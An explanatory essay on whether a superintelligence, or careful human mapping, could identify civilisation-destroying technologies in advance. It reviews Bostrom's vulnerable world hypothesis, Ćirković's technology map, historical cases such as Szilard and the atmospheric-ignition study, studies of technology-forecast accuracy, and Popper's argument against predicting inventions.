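# Using superintelligent AI to identify catastrophic technologies before they are built

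## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A black-ball technology is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Nobody knows whether any such invention is possible. Many writers had raised the worry before 2019, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced most of the terms now used to discuss it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He argued that if such inventions exist, general protection against them would require far closer surveillance of individuals and far stronger global governance than the world has now.

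Some people who take the danger seriously propose mapping possible technologies to find the catastrophic ones in advance, then leaving those few unbuilt while other research continues. In the most ambitious version, a superintelligence draws the map. A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, and it is still hypothetical.

### The urn of inventions

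Bostrom pictures human creativity as drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck because he sees little sign that people have been careful in choosing what to invent. People also cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent things. He uses "technology" broadly, to include scientific ideas, organisational techniques and ideologies as well as machines, so a black ball need not be a device.

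The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn holds at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more exact wording, continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. That death toll is more than double the combined share of humanity that died in the two world wars and the Spanish flu. He deliberately sets the threshold below extinction because he is asking whether the damage would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic preventive measures, and a catastrophe well short of extinction could be.

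Bostrom calls the present world order the semi-anarchic default condition, and it has three features. First, states cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something highly illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population abhors. Second, no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when cooperation goes against their vital security interests. Third, people's motives vary. Most want money, status, comfort and the like, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act to destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

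Bostrom regards the Vulnerable World Hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which catastrophic capabilities are extremely unlikely to emerge even if the world stays as it is. He treats the two as ends of a continuum. By *Which Future?* (2026), he had come to think that people should ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time, rather than whether the hypothesis is true, because the world's vulnerability changes with both technology and institutions.

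Nielsen's notes also contain a thought experiment about why a vulnerable world might look safe to its inhabitants. It describes a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames, so the inhabitants never see a fire and have no reason to expect one. Fire would seem plausible to them only after they had learned a good deal of chemistry, and by then a fire that spread across the sands would be trivial to start. Their long record without fires would therefore be very weak evidence that the planet was safe.

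### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the ways a technology could ruin a civilisation into four types, and explains most of them by imagining that some fact of nature were different and asking what would have followed.

Type 1 is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb requires several kilograms of fissile material, which is very hard and expensive to make. Suppose it had required only an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard would have wanted his colleagues to stop publishing, but he could not have persuaded them without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. A government ban on nuclear physics would have led the excluded physicists to guess at the reason for it. Confiscation would have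 failed too, since glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version of the story, people flee the cities, nobody uses glass or electricity any more, and the authorities execute people on the spot for possessing the wrong materials.

Hundreds of people acting separately could end civilisation if each destroyed a city, and Bostrom thinks that in any large population a few people will want to, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. The more harm each attack does, the more difficult it can be and still end civilisation. Most cities would probably survive if a team of five needed a year to make one small nuclear device. But if the same team could use that year to make something that killed billions, he expects that civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

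In Type 2a, "safe first strike", a technology gives a few powerful actors a much stronger incentive to attack, without making destruction easier or spreading destructive power to ordinary people. During the Cold War each superpower could hit back after a nuclear attack, in part because missile submarines were so hard to find. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes the submarines easy to track, in a world where warheads are also more fragile and launches harder to detect. Whichever side struck first would come through relatively unscathed and the other would be destroyed, so mutual fear could push both towards attack.

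In Type 2b, "worse global warming", many people each gain a little from an act that does a little harm, and the harms add up to devastation that no one could cause alone. Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real one, where emissions that might actually warm the planet by about 3°C would warm it by 15 or 20°C.

Type 0, "surprising strangelets", covers accidents. For example, a high-energy physics experiment might start a self-sustaining process that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form and destroys the planet. Physicists who have analysed this possibility consider its chance negligible, but Bostrom worries that such an analysis could contain a hidden flaw. He reserves the label for cases in which even well-coordinated decision-makers would go ahead because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms.

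### Why Bostrom arrives at surveillance

Bostrom lists four ways a vulnerable world could stabilise itself: restricting technological development, changing the mix of human motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, or establishing effective global governance.

He expects little from general restrictions on technology. A complete halt would require ending nearly all invention everywhere, which he thinks is unrealistic and would sacrifice so much that it would itself amount to an existential catastrophe. He does favour forgoing particularly dangerous lines of work. He also supports differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. But this mostly delays the danger. It offers no lasting answer to an offence-dominant technology, one with which attack stays easier or cheaper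 than defence however far science advances. A world with such a technology could stay vulnerable permanently, which is hard to reconcile with the "time of perils" view that extinction risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the coming period.

Changing people's motives looks like a weak protection. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a given black ball would need one destructive person, hundreds or many thousands. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning four powers of ten, halving the residual reduces it by about 0.3 of one power of ten, or some 7.5 per cent of the range. For the most destructive technologies a single willing person is enough, so a campaign to change motives would have to reach everyone.

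Bostrom gives most weight to the two remaining options, policing and governance, because each handles a threat that the other doesn't. If individuals could easily make nuclear weapons, a state would need enough policing to intercept anyone who started preparing an attack, including people whom no punishment deters. Governance deals with the threat from states. A government with perfect control of its own territory would still be tempted to strike first if it could do so safely, and only something able to bind governments could remove that temptation. Some cases call for both, since if one malicious act could kill billions, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger everybody else. Bostrom thinks that with both in place, most vulnerabilities would be manageable and research could safely continue.

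He describes the surveillance in a vignette, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. When the software flags something suspicious, a human officer at a monitoring station reviews the feed and can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. He estimates that the system would cost about 140 dollars per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He chose the Orwellian name as a reminder that a government could put such a system to other uses.

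Bostrom argues that the surveillance system would have to exist before a specific black ball comes into view, perhaps on standby. He reasons that the system would take years to build, whereas a published discovery could be misused within days or even hours.

Bostrom presents this vignette as what certain vulnerabilities would require, and he expressly declines to judge whether the world should build such a system, all things considered. Much of the criticism nonetheless treats it as a recommendation. Bostrom also warns that better social control could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its will on every part of life, and that people who believed everything they did was being recorded might grow timid and conventional. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way. Even a system on standby carries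 a risk, which he describes as "turnkey totalitarianism".

The scheme has a gap, because a panopticon and world government would do little against strangelets. In a Type 0 case, the people responsible are fully coordinated and approve the fatal step in good faith. To prevent the catastrophe, they would have needed to know that the step was dangerous.

### Looking into the urn

*Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković's reply to Bostrom in the same journal, *Global Policy*, starts from that neglected resource. Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random and puts all his effort into containing the results. He asks why we should wait for a threatening invention to appear and only then police access to it. He would rather reduce the randomness at its source: "look into the urn, identify black balls, and locate them", and presumably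 leave them there.

Ćirković proposes a technology map, which would describe possible technologies before anyone builds them and record what each depends on and how dangerous it would be. It resembles the "tech tree" of strategy games, in which a player must have one invention before reaching the next. He offers the map as an addition to Bostrom's framework and pairs it with a campaign against totalitarianism. He believes totalitarianism radicalises many of the people who end up in the apocalyptic residual (the "Ye Wenjie effect" of his title, named after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*). In his view, growing surveillance could feed that process and so enlarge the group it is meant to stop.

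His charge of randomness is slightly too strong, as he half concedes in a footnote. Bostrom notes that differential technological development makes no sense if the colour of every ball is a complete surprise. He therefore suggests that the balls might have textures that correlate with their colour, and that strings might tie some of them together so that one drags out others, but he does little with this amendment. Nielsen's 2023 notes give a better reason to doubt the random urn. Nielsen points out that random search would barely sample a vast space of possibilities in billions of years, whereas someone who understands the subject looks where danger is likely. Dangerous weapons have usually come from this kind of directed search. Someone carefully mapping hazards could direct a search too, although the understanding that finds a hazard is dual-use, meaning usable for both benefit and harm.

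Ćirković uses a story about his car to explain how anyone could map something so large. The car broke down, and because it had tens of thousands of parts, repair "in its general form" looked exceedingly unpromising (the phrase is Bostrom's, about giving up technology). Ćirković took it to a mechanic instead of replacing every part or having the manufacturer monitor them all continuously. A good mechanic doesn't need to memorise the technical documentation, because he has a compact picture of which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail. Some of that picture can be vague or intuitive without spoiling the repair. By analogy, a useful map of technology could be coarse.

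The comparison makes the proposal easier to grasp, but it also makes it look stronger than it is. Mechanics learn from cars that have already broken, and nobody has a collection of wrecked civilisations to study. Ćirković's more substantial argument is that technology, unlike abstract science or art, always grows through developing, testing and optimising, in steps that engineers can explain in terms of neighbouring technologies. He thinks the same holds for exploratory engineering, which works out what known physics permits people to build before they have the means to build it. That seems right for most engineering, but it is less reassuring about a danger that depends on undiscovered physics, as the atomic bomb did a few decades before 1945.

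Ćirković takes his picture of the finished map from Karl Schroeder's novel *Lady of Mazes* (2005). In the novel, far-future people live in communities with different ways of life, and a system of "tech locks" holds each community at its chosen level of technology. Members of a Native American tribe, for example, may hybridise maize but cannot splice genes. The locks depend on a complete database of human technologies, in which the heroine can call up any invention and see all the others it necessitates, along with the kind of politics it brings. Ćirković cites the novel for the database. A map of this kind would not include the locks' means of enforcement.

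Ćirković also considers the objection that the space of technologies is too complex to map. A critic could add that a technology nobody has yet predicted probably has only tenuous links to existing knowledge. The worst threats might also work through culture and society, for example through a technology that corrupts public discourse, which would be far harder to model than an explosion. Ćirković responds by listing things that were wrongly declared impossible. Auguste Comte held that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, Orville Wright that no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris, and John von Neumann, in 1949, that computing had reached its limits. Ćirković concludes that the burden of proof lies with the sceptic.

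This history is weaker evidence than he would like, because a list of sceptics who were wrong omits all the sceptics who were right. It supports trying to solve the problem, but he admits it doesn't show that the problem is solvable. When someone is deciding whether to give up surveillance because of the map, though, the burden of proof is surely on those who claim the map is complete, since an incomplete one could be fatal.

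### Handing the search to a superintelligence

Ćirković expects AI to play a growing part in forecasting, but his case does not depend on it. The version of the proposal that relies on AI came up informally. Michael Nielsen (2025) had argued in *ASI existential risk* that the main danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it confers, which lowers the barriers to creating dangerous technologies. In his view, this is true whether or not the machine escapes human control. He concluded that much work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, speeds the arrival of catastrophic capabilities.

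A reader's comment on *ASI existential risk* reversed its argument, suggesting that careful enough researchers might align an AI with a principle such as not developing technologies that human institutions cannot keep up with. People have often seen the dangers early. Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction before fission was discovered, and scientists have already warned against "mirror life", a hypothetical form of life with mirror-image molecules. A superintelligence should be able to foresee at least as much, and could then decline to develop the dangerous technology. Another reader thought that very few physical technologies could be ruinous, and would leave the question to superintelligences. A third thought that differential development only buys time, whereas an aligned superintelligence could offer a stable long-term solution.

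These are forum comments of a few sentences each, and they move quickly from two cases in which people foresaw a danger to the expectation that a more intelligent mind would foresee the rest, without counting the cases that people missed. They also conflate two roles. A superintelligence might be an inventor that refrains from building dangerous technologies, or an adviser that identifies them while people decide what to leave alone. Self-restraint by one AI protects the world only if no other AI or human laboratory does the work instead, and in *Which Future?* Nielsen expects many organisations to build systems without such restraints. The adviser's role requires less of the AI but much more of everyone else. One commenter wanted something in between, an AI limited to advice, or one that would intervene only against existential or near-existential threats.

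Nielsen gives the idea some indirect support. He argues that the number of possible technologies grows so fast that almost all of them will never be invented, however long and hard people search. What gets built depends on the ideas and institutions that steer the search. If so, selective non-development (leaving a small number of identified technologies unbuilt while other research continues) would add a few deliberate omissions to an enormous number of accidental ones. This argument would be weaker if the dangerous technologies were also lucrative.

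### Three tasks

No matter who maps the possible technologies, the proposal requires listing them, judging how dangerous each would be, and preventing the dangerous ones from being built.

The list could omit a dangerous technology. On Nielsen's magnesium planet, a list made before the inhabitants understood combustion would leave out fire and still look complete.

Even if the list of possible disasters were complete, the judgements about them could be wrong. Physicists have already considered the strangelet disaster and judged its chance negligible, and the risk is that they are mistaken. Wrongly marking thousands of harmless inventions as black would also do harm, because it would push the world back towards the general halt to technological development that Bostrom regards as a catastrophe in itself.

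Once a dangerous technology has been identified, people must still be kept from building it. In Bostrom's thought experiment about easily made nuclear weapons, Szilard correctly recognizes the danger but still fails to prevent catastrophe. The real superpowers understood well enough what nuclear weapons could do, yet at the peak they held some 70,000 warheads. Bostrom doubts that restriction, secrecy or risk assessment would be enough without other measures. Identifying a dangerous technology can even make prevention harder, because a precise description of it is itself an information hazard.

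How much each task matters depends on the type of vulnerability. For Type 0, a correct judgement that people believe might be nearly the whole remedy, since well-coordinated people who knew that an experiment would destroy the planet would not run it. For the other types, the knowledge does not change people's motives, but it could give them more time to prepare. Bostrom's argument for preparing surveillance in advance, which he offers as one consideration among several, depends on the possibility that a vulnerability may give little warning. A map that gave decades of warning would weaken that argument.

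## How well have people foreseen dangerous technologies?

People have a mixed record of foreseeing dangerous technologies. Readers who suggested that a superintelligence could identify catastrophic technologies in advance cited human successes such as Szilard's idea of the nuclear chain reaction, which came years before physicists could produce one. Physicists also correctly ruled out a fire that would have consumed the atmosphere. But they underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb by a factor of two and a half, and industry released ozone-destroying gases for some forty years before anyone noticed the danger.

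### Szilard and the chain reaction

In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". According to Bostrom, the remark annoyed Szilard so much that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the chain reaction. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each could set off another nucleus, and the number of reactions would double at every step.

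Szilard got this far with little more than James Chadwick's 1932 discovery of the neutron and some reasoning about doubling. But he did not know whether any element would release the necessary neutrons. Nobody discovered fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus that releases them, until December 1938. His 1934 patent application describes reactions that could not have worked, some of them involving particles that nobody had observed.

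Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) uses physicists' papers and interviews to reconstruct Szilard's early attempts to keep dangerous nuclear research secret. Szilard warned the British government that explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs might be possible, and persuaded it to keep his patent on the chain reaction secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. The leading British physicists thought that secrecy was contrary to science and that his chain reaction would not work. Weart notes that the mechanisms Szilard had in mind at the time would indeed not have worked.

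Szilard had foreseen only that a bomb might be possible if a suitable element existed. He was still working through the elements, and had not quite got to uranium, when news of fission reached him in New York in January 1939.

Leo Szilard urged his colleagues at Columbia University to keep work on fission secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, answered "Nuts!" According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant. Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, about 10 per cent, and Rabi objected that 10 per cent was not remote. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

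By the spring of 1939 Szilard had a workable plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. He and his friends persuaded nearly everyone whose cooperation they needed. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality but agreed to abide by the majority. Niels Bohr went along though he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion. Two leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised support.

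Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to withhold its results. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he feared losing priority, and with it the money for work on nuclear power. He also found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. A mistaken press release had led his team to think that the Americans had already published. On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed the team's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

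Physicists succeeded in keeping fission research secret a year later, in June 1940, as German troops pursued the remnants of the French army. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded American journal editors to send him the fission papers they received, and a committee of physicists held back the sensitive ones without government involvement. Fermi had already agreed, after objecting angrily, to withhold a measurement showing that carbon was suitable for use in a reactor. German physicists later measured carbon incorrectly and gave up on using it.

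Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Katja Grace is more doubtful in a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives her conclusions, with a warning that nobody had independently vetted them. She finds that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that it fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. She adds that the patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military, and that it is unclear which of the two Szilard intended.

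Leo Szilard acted on his foresight in 1939, when he and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt that nuclear weapons were feasible. Grace doubts that the committee Roosevelt then set up did much to speed the later American programme. But once the government took the danger seriously, it responded by building the weapon as fast as it could.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

During the war, some of the same physicists had to decide whether their bomb might accidentally destroy the world. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Edward Teller's calculations suggested that the heat of a fission explosion might trigger runaway fusion in the atmosphere, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Teller took the problem to Hans Bethe, a fusion expert who headed the project's theoretical division, and Bethe and others concluded that it could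 not happen. The prospect had so frightened Arthur Compton, another leader of the project, that he thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report of August 1946, a year after the first test. Air is mostly nitrogen. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other because they all carry positive charge, but in very hot air some collide hard enough to react and release energy. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. Most of the loss comes from the electrons in the hot air, which give off radiation as they pass close to nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy escapes instead of keeping the region hot. The question therefore becomes whether, at any temperature,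 the ratio

energy produced by nuclear reactions ÷ energy lost to radiation

rises above one.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were uncertain. They assumed that the nuclei had the largest chance of reacting that their size seemed to allow, and that every reaction released as much energy as one of the most energetic outcomes. Even on these assumptions, energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, which they admitted was disquieting, but only bombs far larger than any under consideration could heat enough air to the temperatures where the margin was small. Even then, the reaction would stop because light passing through the hot air would draw still more energy from the electrons.

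They ended their report by allowing a distant possibility that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and they recommended more work because the argument was complex and the experimental foundations were poor. Teller had written to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, when their conclusions depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that even the oceans, which contain some easily fused heavy hydrogen, would need about twenty times as much of it to sustain an unstoppable reaction, plus a 20-million-megaton explosion to start it.

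The Manhattan Project's calculation of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere is the best precedent for judging whether a technology that doesn't exist yet would be catastrophic. The physicists identified a catastrophe that nobody had seen, worked out what conditions it would require, and reached an answer that has held up as physics has improved. But the chance that such an argument contains an error can easily be larger than the risk it estimates.

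### Castle Bravo and chlorofluorocarbons

Nielsen's *Which Future?* opens with Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test that the United States carried out at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in 1954. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, an excess some 600 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The unexpected fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation and killed an uncertain number. The designers had believed that lithium-7, one of two forms of lithium in the bomb, would do nothing. It reacted far faster than they had expected and accounted for most of the excess.

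Nielsen says he is glad that physicists were wrong about the lithium and right about the nitrogen. Luck may have played some part, but the physicists also handled uncertainty differently in the two calculations. In the atmospheric study, they gave the poorly known reaction the most dangerous value they could justify, while the Bravo designers set theirs to zero. However, the Bravo designers were estimating a likely yield, whereas the atmospheric study was meant to find an upper limit.

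More careful calculation would not have helped people foresee the harm from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Chemists introduced them around 1930 to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. CFCs were excellent by those tests because they hardly react with anything, and manufacturers later put them into aerosol cans and foams as well. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland asked where the gas was going. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so they eventually drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it on, and can then attack another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields life on the surface from ultraviolet light.

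The chemical stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also let them reach the stratosphere, where they could destroy ozone. Molina and Rowland predicted this from theory, before anyone had measured damage to the ozone layer, and their warning eventually contributed to the 1987 international agreement to cut production. But nobody predicted the severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that British scientists reported in 1985. Other researchers traced it to reactions on the surfaces of particles in polar clouds, which the models of the time had left out.

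### What the successes had in common

A chain reaction and a burning atmosphere both depend on a ratio exceeding one. A chain reaction grows if each neutron leads, on average, to more than one further neutron, and the air would burn if it gained energy faster than it lost it. In both cases physicists knew the mechanism and which quantity they needed to determine, even before they could measure it. The Bravo designers also knew the mechanism, but they left out an interaction. For four decades nobody connected the CFCs in refrigerators with the stratosphere, so nobody had an equation for the danger.

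Knowing the mechanism behind a technology isn't quite enough to foresee it, because forecasters can be right about one design and overlook others. In 1939 Bohr, Fermi and the French team all thought an atomic bomb was unlikely for many years, if ever. Weart notes that they were entirely correct about the bomb they were picturing, which would have used tons of natural uranium. They had not seriously considered the much rarer materials that made a practical weapon possible.

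Someone drawing a technology map could follow the 1946 report and assume the worst wherever a quantity is unknown. That would have helped with the lithium but not with the ozone layer, since the method applies only to interactions already on the list. Applied to every new technology, it would also rule out many harmless ones, because few people could argue for the safety of a new chemical as tightly as physicists did for nitrogen.

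These four cases are also a biased sample. People tell the story of Szilard's walk because the bomb worked. If no element could sustain a chain reaction, his patent would be obscure and the physicists who dismissed him would look sensible. People tend to forget warnings that prove false. In 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, worried that an underwater nuclear test might ignite the sea. In 1975 a radiation physicist writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* revived the fear that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and met with scorn. It is too early to tell whether the recent warning about mirror life is correct.

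People also undercount the misses, because a danger nobody has recognised does not appear on any list. Calculating a fair success rate requires forecasts that people wrote down in advance and someone later scored in full.

### Forecasts that somebody scored

The best-known list of technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000* (1967), in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to grade each forecast on a five-point scale. A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was at least "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized". About 45 per cent were accurate. The share was about 80 per cent for computers and communication, and below half in every other field.

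Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, infers that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that responsible people could be found who thought each innovation on their main list very likely, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. For a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, they would have accepted odds of up to five to one, or 83 per cent, so Muehlhauser reasons that they must have put the main list higher than that. He also warns that many forecasts were vague, and that there is no record of what other informed people expected in 1967, so nobody can say how hard the innovations were to predict.

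Soldiers and defence analysts seem to have done better. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 predictions for 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. One prediction was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world as a tested system, a product on sale or equipment in use. They could give partial credit, and each prediction received at least four assessments. The average score was 0.76. Technologies that gather or process information averaged 0.87, while those with mainly physical effects, such as weapons, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

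The 0.76 figure may be misleading. The researchers worked for the Army's research laboratory and were civilian colleagues of the judges. They dropped vague statements and changed each "may be possible" to "will be available", which could count against a careful forecaster. Some forecasts contradicted each other, so they could not all be right. For example, one source expected laser weapons on aircraft and another expected none. The researchers also note that a major American weapon takes about two decades to get from concept to first use, so some forecasters may have been describing projects that had already begun.

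Measured accuracy can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the forecasters. Kott and Perconti also report a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, who counted a forecast as successful only if the event came within 30 per cent of the predicted interval. By that rule, a forecast for twenty years ahead has to be right to within six years. About 38 per cent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 per cent of those for eleven years or more. In another study, 13 of 18 thirty-year predictions about mental health care proved correct.

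Older forecasts fared no better than Kahn and Wiener's. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Technical expertise helped only slightly, and expertise in the subject did not help at all. People predicted the effects of technologies significantly less well than the technologies themselves.

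Statistical methods have not yet improved technology forecasting much. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods that extrapolate trends, examined 327 articles in full and kept only 25. The rest failed at least one basic requirement, such as testing the method on data not used to build it. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) reports such a test, with 2,393 predictions per model about whether the best available performance on a capability would advance in a given year between 2005 and 2023. In most years, a model that used only four measures of each capability's past advances was better at ranking which capabilities were likely to advance than a model that added twenty indicators about products on the market. Advances that the larger model rated as likely happened less often than it predicted.

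### From ordinary technologies to catastrophic ones

In one respect, these scores understate what a mapmaker could do, because a mapmaker only has to work out which technologies are possible and what they would do. A forecaster has to predict whether and when people will build something, which depends on money, demand and politics as well as physics. Kahn and Wiener's forecast that nuclear explosives would be used for mining and excavation was among their worst rated. It failed because the practice never caught on, but a map that listed the technique as possible would have been correct, since engineers can dig that way.

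Mapping dangerous technologies is harder than past forecasting in other ways. Forecasters have done best with computers and communications, which Albright attributes to trends in capability and cost that were already visible in 1967. A catastrophic technology might instead depend on crossing a threshold, with no gradual trend leading up to it, as the nuclear chain reaction did. Kott and Perconti left out nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, so their figure covers none of the weapons people fear most. Mapping dangers also requires predicting the effects of technologies, and Wise found that people were weakest at predicting effects.

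The most serious gap in these studies is that none measures what share of the technologies that arrived had been predicted, which is what someone trying to identify catastrophic technologies needs to know. A hit rate gives only the share of predicted technologies that arrived, so a forecaster could be right about all 81 entries on a list and still miss the one invention that mattered. Kott and Perconti call this omission a profound limitation of their own study and of the field, and they warn that a country that fails to anticipate a critical weapon may face "a catastrophic surprise".

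If catastrophic technologies are rare, even a good assessor will raise many false alarms. Suppose that one technology in a thousand is catastrophic, and that an assessor correctly flags 90 per cent of the catastrophic ones but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. The assessor would raise about fifty false alarms for each catastrophic technology, and would still miss one catastrophic technology in ten. Nobody knows the true proportions, but a level of accuracy that would be impressive in ordinary forecasting could be almost useless here.

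The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on shorter-term questions, to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. Nobody can score those estimates for decades, so the organisers also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that superforecasters in the top fifth at this task put the risk at 0.4 per cent, while those in the bottom fifth put it at 7 per cent. Among experts the figures were 1.1 and 32 per cent. This is some evidence for the lower estimates, if people who understand their opponents' arguments also judge the danger better. But someone can be good at guessing what colleagues believe without knowing what an uninvented technology would do. In 1939, a physicist who predicted his colleagues' views perfectly would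 have expected no atomic bomb for many years.

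## Can an invention be predicted before it is made?

Kahn, Wiener and the other forecasters mostly went wrong for ordinary reasons, such as missing data and bad guesses about what people would buy. Some philosophers think that predicting an invention is also logically impossible, even with better data and greater intelligence. If they are right, a superintelligence might be no more able than people to draw a complete technology map.

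### Popper, MacIntyre and Deutsch

The philosopher of science Karl Popper aimed his version of the argument at "historicism", his name for theories such as Marx's that claim to find laws of history and use them to foretell its next stage. He gave it in a 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* lists its five steps, which in slightly different words are:

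1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for historical prediction.
5. Therefore historicists have a mistaken aim, and historicism collapses.

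The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper found this step convincing on its own, because if knowledge really grows, people cannot know today what they will learn only tomorrow. Naimisha Forest gives the example of the internet. Anyone who had understood in 1957 how it would work would have made that understanding part of the knowledge of 1957. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, illustrates the step from 2 to 3 with Thomas Malthus, who expected growing populations to starve. Malthus could not have known what later generations would learn about producing food and controlling births.

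Popper admitted that his case for step 2 was not a logical proof, but said he had proved elsewhere that no predictor, human or machine, could predict its own future results by scientific methods. He also exempted conditional predictions, such as an economist's forecast that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. Much of a technology map would consist of conditional predictions, since an entry would describe what a device would do if someone built it. Popper's argument does not rule out such predictions, but someone has to think of the device before making them.

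Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates this problem in *After Virtue* (1981) with a story set in the Old Stone Age. Someone predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, then realises that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody will invent it in the future. MacIntyre concludes that predicting an invention requires saying what it is, which amounts to inventing it.

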